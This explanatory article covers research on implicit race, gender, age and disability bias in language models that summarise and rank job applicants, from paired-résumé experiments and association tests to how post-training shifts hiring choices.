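# Implicit bias in language models that summarise and rank people

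## How do language models summarise and rank people, and what counts as bias?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Employers use these models to write short professional summaries of job applicants and to rank applicants against a job post. Two applicants with the same record may receive different summaries or rankings because one is named Emily and the other Lakisha. This is implicit bias if nobody asked for the difference and the model's output gives no sign of it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that change only the name, or some other hint of group membership, and compare the results.

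In December 2025 SHRM, an American human resources (HR) association, surveyed more than 1,700 HR professionals for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of their organisations, 27% used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in HR. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in HR. Common uses in recruiting include résumé screening and candidate matching (SHRM, 2026). The survey covered AI of every kind, so the share of employers that screen people with language models is probably smaller. SHRM also did not weight the answers to represent employers at large.

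### From application to shortlist

Ana Torres, an invented applicant, is one of 600 people applying for a job as a payroll accountant. Her résumé includes her name, a degree from 1998, fluent Spanish and time as treasurer of a women's accounting society. Each is an identity cue, meaning anything in a résumé that suggests a group the applicant belongs to, here by sex, ethnicity or age. Only her work as treasurer, and perhaps her Spanish, bears on whether she can run a payroll.

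In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a two-stage hiring system based on interviews with several corporations that use language models in hiring. An embedding model ranks résumés by their similarity to the job post, and a language model then summarises only the top-ranked ones. Non-disclosure agreements prevented the researchers from giving details of the companies, so it is hard to say how typical the design is.

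An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text, and an embedding model produces these lists in such a way that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the job post becomes (4, 3), Torres's résumé (3, 4), another accountant's résumé (8, 6) and a chef's résumé (0, 5). Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction. To calculate it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

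cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|), where |a| = √(a₁² + a₂²)

For Torres this gives (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The other accountant scores 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, the maximum, because (8, 6) points in the same direction as (4, 3) and length doesn't affect the score. The chef scores 15 / 25 = 0.6. A résumé's rank is one plus the number of résumés with a higher similarity, so Torres ranks second of these three. The system keeps a fixed number of the top résumés, say 50 of the 600.

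If the employer leaves the applicant's name in, the embedding model processes it with the rest of the résumé and produces a list of numbers with no separate entry for the name. Changing Ana to Andrew can therefore shift many of the numbers slightly. This hardly matters for an applicant in 5th or 500th place, but near a cutoff around 50th place, where many résumés may be almost equally similar to the job post, it can decide whether anyone sees the application.

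If Torres passes the screening, a language model receives the résumé and an instruction such as "Summarise this candidate's experience in 100 words". A recruiter reads the summary and may not open the résumé. A model may instead score the material. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built such a system in 2024 using real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They asked the model, in a single prompt, for a prose summary of each applicant, ratings from 1 to 5 for experience, professionalism and fit, and an overall hiring recommendation on the same scale.

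Developers train the models that write such summaries in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given the line "Summarise this résumé in three sentences", a base model might well continue with another instruction, since lines like that often appear in lists of exercises. Post-training then uses example answers and feedback to turn the base model into an assistant, which responds to the same line with a summary. Most hiring products use post-trained models to write text and embedding models to rank candidates, and developers generally build both on a pretrained language model.

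Language models have changed where bias in screening can come from. Older screening software learned from ratings that people had given to earlier applicants, so it could copy the raters' prejudices. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a language model can assess candidates without such ratings, using general training text and a short description of the task. An employer with an unbiased hiring record may therefore acquire a biased tool. Gaebler and colleagues credit post-training with preventing much of the overt discrimination that models produce without it, but they add that it may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict.

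### Explicit and implicit bias

Bias is explicit when it is stated, as when a recruiter types "prefer men under 35" into the prompt or a model writes that a woman would not suit a building site. Implicit bias is a difference in treatment that follows an unstated group association, and the model's output may deny it or not mention it. For example, a model might write that Ana Torres "supported" the payroll team and that Andrew Torres, with the same résumé, "ran" it. Neither summary mentions sex, and if the recruiter asks the model whether sex played a part, the reply may well be no.

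In psychology, "implicit" usually refers to associations that people hold without being fully aware of them. Applied to a language model, the word describes a pattern in the outputs and need not imply anything about awareness. A single summary will seldom reveal the pattern. For example, "supported the payroll team" seems unremarkable until someone compares it with Andrew's summary.

Seshadri and colleagues use the established distinction between representational harm, which is portraying a group negatively, demeaning it or erasing it, and allocational harm, which is distributing opportunities or resources unfairly. A résumé summary doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is a description that a recruiter uses to decide whom to interview. Seshadri and colleagues object that earlier tests of allocational harm mostly asked models for a yes or no, or for a salary figure, which is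 not how companies use them. This is a good objection, because a model could answer "yes" to both Torreses and still describe them differently. But a difference in wording affects who gets a job only if readers act on it, so showing allocational harm requires evidence about readers as well as models.

### The paired-résumé test

Researchers developed the standard test for such differences, the paired-résumé test, to study human employers. Ordinary employment data cannot settle whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that the data doesn't record. Some researchers therefore sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews, but no two actors match in everything, and the actors knew the study's purpose. In a paired-résumé test, researchers avoid both problems by submitting the same résumé with different identity cues and comparing the outcomes.

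The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), for which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They used Massachusetts birth records to pick names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked members of the public what race each name suggested, and dropped names, such as Jerome, that people did not associate with the intended race. Most advertisements received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and the researchers randomly chose one of each kind to carry a Black-sounding name.

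Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Stronger résumés did not close the gap. They raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, and the smaller rise could easily be due to chance. The experiment ended at the invitation to interview, so it did not measure who would have got the job.

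In a later and much larger experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest American companies. Within 30 days the companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. Adjusted for other features of the applications, the gap was 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

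Kline and colleagues found no significant gender gap on average because some companies favoured men, others favoured women, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Similarly, a language model can strongly favour men in some occupations and women in others, even when its average gap across many occupations is near zero.

The test is cleaner with models than with employers in one respect, because a researcher can give a model the same document twice with only one word changed. An employer would notice two identical résumés under different names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different résumés and rely on chance to balance them. But a model may produce different text from the same input, so one changed summary proves little. Seshadri and colleagues therefore generated each summary five times.

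A name may suggest social class as well as race. If so, the gap between Emily and Lakisha partly reflects whether employers imagine a middle-class applicant or a poor one. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, the Black names did belong to people whose mothers had less schooling, on average, than the mothers of people with the white names. But within each race, names from better-educated families did not draw more callbacks, as they should have if employers were reacting to class. This test has limited statistical power because the study used only about nine names for each combination of race and sex. Kline and colleagues, with many more applications, likewise found no clear differences between first names within the same race and sex.

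Surveys of how people perceive names suggest the opposite. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected over 150,000 judgements of 1,000 names from 11,530 respondents. People assumed that someone with a typically Black or Hispanic name had less education and a lower income than someone with a typically white name. Even when one survey stated the person's degree, respondents still placed Black names in a lower class, although the difference was much smaller for graduates of elite private universities. The choice of names matters too. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. For example, they were less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black names than DaShawn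 and Tanisha.

These findings are compatible, since people can associate a name with a social class without letting that association decide whom they call back. Still, the findings limit what a name experiment can establish. Gaebler and colleagues checked that language models could identify the race and gender their altered applications were meant to convey, and in most cases the models did so more than 90% of the time. This confirms that the models can detect race, but they may also detect other things, such as social class. A paired-résumé test therefore measures the combined effect of everything the name suggests. That matters for explaining the bias, even if it may make no difference to an applicant who loses an interview.

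### Equal treatment and equal selection rates

Studies in this area often use two measures, both based on a group's selection rate, which is the share of its candidates who advance. The callback gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates, in percentage points. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a system advances 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 21%, so the callback gap is 9 points and the impact ratio is 21 / 30 = 0.7. If the employer became ten times as selective, with rates of 3% and 2.1%, the gap would shrink to 0.9 points while the ratio stayed at 0.7.

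The choice of measure affects how the experiments on human employers compare. The racial gap in contact rates falls only from 3.2 percentage points in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study to about 2 in that of Kline and colleagues. The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.92, which looks like a far greater improvement, largely because the large companies in the second study contacted a much higher share of applicants of both races.

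An employer can calculate an impact ratio from its real applicants, and New York City requires one in its audits of automated hiring tools. But a ratio below 1 does not show that the tool treats anyone differently because of their group. Gaebler and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for the teaching jobs. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants when only the top score counted as a pass, but white applicants passed more often when the top two scores counted. The estimates were imprecise, and the researchers could not tell whether the differences came from the model or from the applicants' qualifications.

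"Fair" can mean that a system treats candidates who differ only by group the same way, which a paired-résumé test checks, or that it selects candidates from each group at the same rate. A system can meet either definition without meeting the other.

Software that ignores names but rejects anyone with a break in employment during the past five years would pass a paired-résumé test, because changing Ana to Andrew would not affect its decision. If 40 of 100 men but only 28 of 100 women had unbroken records, perhaps because more of the women took time off to look after children, the impact ratio would still be 0.7. Gaebler and colleagues regard the paired test as conservative because it can miss a rule that disadvantages a group through something other than the cues the experimenter changed.

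Suppose 50 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men meet the required standard for a job. A model lowers the score of every résumé with a woman's name, just enough that 30 women and 30 men are selected. The selection rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But the model has rejected 20 qualified women who would each have been selected under a man's name.

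## How do associations between groups and jobs get into a pretrained model?

During pretraining, a model learns which words tend to appear together, including which names and pronouns appear near which jobs. As a result, it can treat women's names differently from men's even if nobody wrote a rule about women. Researchers have measured these associations for about a decade but still disagree about how well the associations predict what a model does with a job application.

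### What predicting text teaches a model

In pretraining, a program gives the model the start of a passage, such as "The nurse said that", and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually comes next slightly more probable. It repeats this for an enormous number of passages.

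Suppose the next word after this phrase is "she" 80 times out of 100 and "he" the other 20. The standard penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. One that gives "she" 0.8 and "he" 0.2 does better:

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50

Training pushes the model towards the proportions in the text because matching them gives the lowest average loss. An even split would be a worse prediction when the text is uneven.

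A model predicts text better if words that appear in similar contexts have similar internal representations. Counting phrases is not enough, because most passages contain combinations of words that were not in its training data. "Nurse" and "midwife" both appear near "ward" and "patient", so what the model learns about pronouns near one of them carries over to the other. Similarly, if one name appears mostly in company announcements and another mostly in crime reports, the model will predict different words around each, even if no sentence compares the two. Dialects also pick up associations this way, because their spellings and grammar appear more often with some topics and descriptions than with others.

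This differs from learning a stated opinion. "The nurse said that she was tired" makes no claim about who should be a nurse. The training text may also contain many sentences saying that men and women make equally good nurses, and the model can learn to produce one when asked about the subject. It may still predict "she" after "nurse", because the two kinds of sentence train it to make different predictions.

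Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe a similar split in people. People rate the word "cause" as neutral, but it tends to appear with words like "damage" and "illness", and in indirect tests they associate it with bad things. On this view, people can acquire implicit bias by picking up regularities in their surroundings, whatever they believe about them.

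Some of these regularities are true. Most nurses are women, and a model that had not learned this would be worse at writing about nursing. Jessica (2024), a contributor to a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, argues in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* that developers cannot easily remove the unwanted associations while keeping the many others that make a model useful. But a fact about a group can mislead when applied to one applicant. Ana Torres's résumé already shows that she is an accountant, so the share of accountants who are women is not evidence for or against her.

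### The Word Embedding Association Test

Researchers first studied these associations in word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word a single list of numbers, whatever sentence it appears in. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text. These were made with GloVe, a method that counts how often words occur within ten words of each other and gives similar lists to words that tend to appear near the same words.

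Their test imitates the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into paired categories. Someone who is quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do is taken to associate flowers with pleasantness. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. For a word w and two sets of words A and B, the score is the word's mean similarity to A minus its mean similarity to B:

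s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) for a in A − mean of cos(w, b) for b in B

Suppose there are two career words, office (1, 0) and salary (4, −3), and two family words, home (0, 1) and family (−3, 4). If the vector for John is (4, 3), its cosine similarities to the career words are 0.8 and 0.28, with a mean of 0.54. Its similarities to the family words are 0.6 and 0, with a mean of 0.30. John's score is 0.54 − 0.30 = 0.24. If the vector for Amy is (3, 4), the same calculation gives a score of −0.24.

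The effect size compares two sets of names, X and Y:

d = (mean score of X − mean score of Y) / standard deviation of the scores of all names in X and Y

If we add Paul at (1, 1) and Lisa at (2, 2), both score 0 because they are equally close to both sets of words. The men's mean score is 0.12, the women's is −0.12, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.17, so d = 0.24 / 0.17 = 1.41. The largest possible value is 2, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. But d would still be 1.41 if all four scores were a tenth of the size. It measures how cleanly the two sets of names separate, so it can be high even when the differences in similarity are tiny.

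Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from earlier psychological studies and reproduced every human association they tested. In the embeddings, flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were (d = 1.50), white-sounding names were closer than Black-sounding names (1.41), and young people's names were closer than old people's (1.21). Men's names were closer to career words and women's to family words (1.81). Across 50 occupations, how strongly the embeddings associated a job title with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in that job who were women.

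They also tested the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, and again the white-sounding names were closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 on two different word lists. This is suggestive, but the embeddings had not been used to screen anyone. In an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) explained that they had assumed closeness to pleasant words was a proxy for an invitation to interview. Later researchers examined whether this assumption holds.

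WEAT has other weaknesses as a measure of implicit bias. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that it combines explicit and implicit bias. The way embeddings are built supports this, because an openly racist post and a routine news report both change the counts. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The test also needs access to embeddings, so outsiders can't apply it directly to a commercial model that only returns text.

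### The same words in two dialects

Later researchers tested the predictions of language models themselves. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. They put a text into a prompt that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities that models gave to various adjectives. For example, one text began "I be so happy when I wake up", as in African American English, and a matching text began "I am so happy when I wake up".

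One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations that had the same meaning. A second set used unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which is less controlled but more realistic, because people who speak differently often also talk about different things. The two sets gave broadly consistent results. The 12 models, all now several generations old, were four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

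The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These were also among the five adjectives that Americans in a 1933 study most often chose to describe African Americans. Hofmann and colleagues ran the same comparison with Appalachian English and with texts containing errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard English could not explain the results.

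They then asked the models to match speakers to occupations. Jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest association with African American English, while cook, soldier, guard and several jobs in entertainment had the strongest. Jobs that the models associated more strongly with the dialect tended to have lower prestige. This pattern held in every model, though less clearly in GPT-3.5. The association accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige, so there were many exceptions.

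When the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, the answers were much more favourable. To measure the effect of post-training, they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. Feedback training reduced overt prejudice but left covert prejudice roughly unchanged. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives the models openly applied to African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The adjectives associated with the dialect scored −1.15 before and −1.03 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

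Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this happened because developers filter overt racism out of the training text and penalise it during feedback, while common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by retraining a model with such examples. The comparison also uses only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.

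The job results are also imperfect evidence about hiring. The models were given only a tweet, whereas a recruiter's model would have a work history, and most applicants write their résumés in standard English. Dialect is more likely to matter if an employer uses a model to assess interview transcripts or, as Hofmann and colleagues mention, social media posts.

### Passing explicit tests and failing indirect ones

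*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that needs only a model's written answers. The prompt lists words such as "wedding", "office" and "salary" and asks the model to write either Julia or Ben after each one. The score is the share of family words given to Julia plus the share of career words given to Ben, minus 1. A score of 1 means every word followed the stereotype, 0 means no overall lean, and −1 means every word went against it.

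In one test of gender and science, GPT-4 assigned five of seven humanities subjects to "girl" and five of seven science subjects to "boy", which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In a test of race, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", which gives a score of 1.

In the second test, the model assigns roles to two people. It writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then says which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. In a hiring version, it recommends one candidate for an executive job and the other for a secretary job, where one candidate is Black and the other is white. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate for executive.

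Bai and colleagues ran both tests on eight post-trained models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, and Alpaca. The main evaluation ran from March to May 2024 and covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed a significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each test, though the bias was weaker in the decisions than in the word associations. Models refused to answer about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word association prompts.

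GPT-4 had done well on explicit tests. When a question lacked the information needed for an answer, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time, and it overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Jessica explains that post-training changes a model's responses to the kinds of input it covers, but doesn't guarantee how the model will respond to other kinds. A list of words to sort does not look much like a question about prejudice. The format of the tests probably contributes as well, because a model can easily be fair when "not enough info" is an option, but can only be fair by mixing its answers when it must write Julia or Ben after every word.

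Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on newer models, using 15 of the stereotypes. They tested the models with and without reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, against 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed. There was no corresponding drop for words like "cause", which have no connection with social groups, so reasoning does not seem to suppress learned associations in general.

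The Claude result is especially informative because both conditions used the same model, and switching on reasoning doesn't change what the model learned in pretraining. A low score therefore shows only that an association didn't affect the answer under those conditions, and the model may still have learned it.

### Do association scores predict decisions?

Bias measured in word embeddings mostly did not predict bias in the systems built on them. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two across several tasks and languages, using WEAT, a test of word associations, to measure bias in the embeddings. They found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and in many cases the correlation was absent or negative.

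One possible reason is that the association tests and the tasks used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reports a new analysis using word lists taken from the tasks. The correlation became moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but stayed low or absent for detecting hate speech. Even in the pronoun task, embeddings with a WEAT association score of zero produced a gap between groups of about 0.1 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, which an employer relying on that score would have missed.

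Studies of pretrained language models have had similar trouble. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), researchers trained five models to identify people's occupations from their biographies, a task fairly close to reading résumés. Some association measures correlated strongly with bias in that task and others much less, but five models are too few to say which measures are reliable. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes a correlation between association and task bias that was strong when researchers measured both on the same dataset, but nearly disappeared (r² = 0.025) when they measured association on a different one.

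So the choice of words can determine the result, even in the newer tests. In Bai and colleagues' study, the strongest racial associations involved the word "black". Associations were weaker for African and Arab names, and there was no significant bias for Asian or Hispanic names. Résumés normally contain names rather than the word "black", so the strongest associations may be the least relevant to hiring. Some words also have meanings unrelated to people. Apsel and Jones suggest that this is why reasoning hardly changed the scores for skin tone and weight, which rely on words such as "dark" and "thin".

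A test can also miss a bias because nobody thought to include the right words. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an expert in the United States who doesn't think to test for caste, and so overlooks bias against certain Indian surnames.

Jessica makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that a researcher can usually find some prompts that produce a large effect because there are so many possible prompts and so little agreement on how to sample them. She recommends asking how likely a task is to occur in practice, and gives summarising and ranking résumés as an example.

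Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete a word test and then the matching choice, and found that each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped choice by about 2.68. A 50% chance of such a choice at a score of 0 would become 73% at a score of 1. But both tasks were in the same prompt, so GPT-4 may have chosen Ben for the management workshop partly to be consistent with having just written "Ben" after "management". The researchers also designed the choices to mirror the word lists, which they acknowledge may make the test less realistic.

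Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested associations and decisions separately in eight recent models, using Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the country's elite. In the association test, each model divided 100 probability points among possible universities or types of school for a person with a given surname. In the decision test, the model scored invented applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid, whose profiles differed only in the name.

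| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Extra decision points for elite surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −1.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.15 |

For five of the eight models, including Gemini and Claude, the effect on decisions was practically zero by a standard set in advance. The estimates for GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano were too imprecise to tell, and Llama 4 Maverick showed a very slight preference for elite surnames. Across the models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, but the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. The near-zero effects are better evidence than the correlation, and they show that a model can associate a surname strongly with high status and still give its owner the same score as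 anyone else.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Abdullah X's models scored one applicant at a time on four kinds of relevant evidence, and in the main test the prompt gave the weight for each. Bai and colleagues' models had to choose between two people with almost no information about them except what the models had just generated. GPT-4 showed less bias when Bai and colleagues instead asked it for a yes or no about one person. For example, it answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science. The models also came from different generations, and a Chilean surname may not affect a decision the same way as a Black or female first name.

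Hiring systems can resemble either experiment. A model that rates each résumé against fixed criteria does something close to Abdullah X's task. A model that must choose between two almost equally qualified accountants has less evidence to separate them, so a name can more easily affect its decision.

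## Are base models more or less biased than the assistants trained from them?

In the largest hiring experiments that include both kinds of model, base models treat men and women, and older and younger applicants, more evenly on average than the assistants trained from them. But many of these base models respond very little to qualifications, and a model that chose at random would look fair too. Post-training makes a model respond more strongly to almost everything in an application, so it is hard to tell whether it also changes bias in particular.

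### Getting a choice from a base model

A base model given two résumés and the question "Which accountant should we interview?" may well write a third résumé instead of answering, so researchers need a way to turn its continuation into a choice.

One way to measure a model's preference between two candidates is to read the probabilities it gives to the next word. Suppose a prompt describes Ana Torres as candidate 1 and another accountant as candidate 2, and ends with "The better candidate is number". The model might give a probability of 0.12 to "1", 0.08 to "2" and 0.80 to everything else. If we count only "1" and "2", the probability that the model picks Torres is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6.

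Constrained output applies the same idea while the model is generating text. Software sets to zero the probability of every continuation that would break a required format, rescales the other probabilities, and picks from the remaining continuations. This always produces a valid choice, even if the model had given almost no probability to either answer. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) used this method and allowed only the two applicants' full names as answers.

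Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, instead told models to answer "1" or "2" and retried when a model wrote anything else. They left out one base model, Qwen2.5-3B, because it needed too many retries. A model may also favour whichever candidate comes first. Wang and colleagues therefore randomised the order, and Bone and colleagues ran every comparison equally often in both orders.

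### When the résumé states race, gender and disability

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues released a study of 20 post-trained models and 9 base models, covering 177 occupations that account for nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 applicants, drawing education, experience, grades and skills from public data about the job. They made eight versions of each applicant's résumé, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two applicants.

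The two applicants in a pair also had different qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic affected the choice. The regression gives each characteristic a weight, which is the change it makes to the logarithm of the odds of being chosen, so a weight of zero means no effect.

Ten of the comparisons match a post-trained model with the base model behind it. In these, the weight for being female was 0.0255 in the base models and 0.1263 after post-training. Raising e to the power of the weight converts it into odds:

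e^0.1263 = 1.135

The model's odds of choosing a woman over an otherwise identical man were therefore 1.135 to 1, so it chose her 53.2% of the time (1.135 / 2.135), compared with 50.6% for the base models. Wang and colleagues report this difference as a 396% increase in the female advantage, because the weight grew by 0.1008, which is 3.96 times its original size.

The advantage for Black candidates grew by 413%, which raised their share of choices against otherwise identical white candidates from 50.5% to 52.4%. The disability penalty grew by 152%, and disabled candidates' share fell from 49.1% to 47.8%. Despite the large relative changes, both shares moved by less than two percentage points, though this would affect many people if employers used the models widely. All 20 post-trained models favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Some favoured disabled candidates, while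 others penalised them.

The disability penalty was larger when the résumé contained less information. Some of the invented applicants had no work experience, and their résumés also left out the skills that a job history would have shown. Among post-trained models in the matched pairs, disabled candidates had odds about 8.5% lower than otherwise identical candidates when they had experience, and about 16% lower when they didn't. The advantage for women was roughly half as large among candidates without experience.

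Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 169 experiments in which human employers gave 32% fewer positive responses to Black applicants and 41% fewer to disabled applicants. Post-trained models, by contrast, chose Black candidates 9% more often and disabled candidates only 6% less often. The comparison is rough because employers in such experiments usually have to infer race from a name and can reply to as many applicants as they like.

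Each résumé in this study stated the applicant's gender, race and disability status, so the results concern explicit cues. American applicants seldom state their race on a résumé, and a post-trained model may respond quite differently to the words "Black or African American" than to the name Lakisha. Caution is warranted because Hofmann and colleagues found that feedback training improved what a model wrote about African Americans but barely changed its associations with their dialect.

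### Does the post-training data explain the disability penalty?

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI and the only one in their study with fully public training data. The first stage of its post-training uses about 2.15 million example conversations, of which 110,295 concern safety. The researchers used language models to classify the safety examples and checked samples of the results by hand.

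Gender came up in 5.8% of the safety examples, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%. The gap was wider among examples containing arguments for a group's equal standing, where disability had 34% fewer than gender and 40% fewer than race.

The researchers also examined Olmo's internal calculations. They changed one label in a prompt, for example from "non-disabled" to "disabled", and measured how far this moved the model towards choosing the candidate with that label. By the last layer of the network, post-training had made the labels for Black and female candidates help those candidates more, and the label for disabled candidates harm them more.

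This fits the idea that models learn to favour the groups that the safety examples defend, but three groups are too few to establish it. The examples defend racial equality more often than gender equality, yet across all the models, post-training increased the advantage for women more than the advantage for Black candidates. Retraining Olmo with more examples about disability would test the idea directly by showing whether the disability penalty shrinks.

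### When the model sees only names and graduation dates

Bone and colleagues used cues closer to those on a real résumé. They signalled race and gender with names from Kline and colleagues' experiment on large employers, and age with a graduation date that made the applicant under 35 or over 45. They tested ten open models from ten developers, each in a base and a post-trained version, on 76 occupations that usually require a degree. Each prompt contained a vacancy and two short profiles listing a name, job title, degree, university and skills. Only one profile changed between versions of the prompt, and the callback rate was the share of 20 trials in which the model chose that profile.

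Post-training raised callbacks for Black applicants relative to white applicants by an average of 1.5 percentage points, but the average shift was close to zero without Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Gemma 3's callback gap fell from 7.1 points against Black applicants to 0.2, and Granite 4's went from 6.5 points against them to 1.0 in their favour. Post-training also shifted callbacks towards women by an average of 1.1 points, or 0.5 without Nemotron Nano 3.

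The result for age was more consistent. Post-training lowered callbacks for older applicants by 3.6 points relative to younger ones, which widened the average gap from 2.1 points to 5.7. The gap shifted against older applicants in eight of the ten models. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, post-training again disadvantaged older applicants, but by only 0.075 of a point.

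The Allen Institute for AI has also published intermediate versions of Olmo from post-training, so Bone and colleagues could measure the age gap after each stage. The base model's gap was 5.1 points. It rose to 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. It was 9.4 after the next stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and 9.3 after the last, which rewards answers that a program can check.

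Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest improvement in how well Olmo matched applicants' skills to the vacancy. Bone and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between better selection and less bias. But skill matching kept improving in the two later stages while the age gap narrowed slightly, so better matching doesn't always come with more bias. The study covered a single model family and didn't identify which training examples widened the gap.

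### Rejection by nine models out of ten

An applicant rejected by one employer's model can apply elsewhere, but this helps less if other employers' models make the same choices. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half of the trials. By this measure, the base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%.

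Some exclusion would happen by chance. If all ten models tossed coins, an applicant would lose with at least nine of them about 1% of the time:

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 0.011

If the models always agreed, about half of all applicants would be excluded, because each comparison rejects one applicant. The rise to 17.3% mainly reflects greater agreement about who is better qualified. Agreement about race, gender and age also increased, but by much less.

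Bias explains why some groups fared worse than others. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% with base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% after post-training. The gap between the most and least excluded groups therefore grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of their exclusion rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

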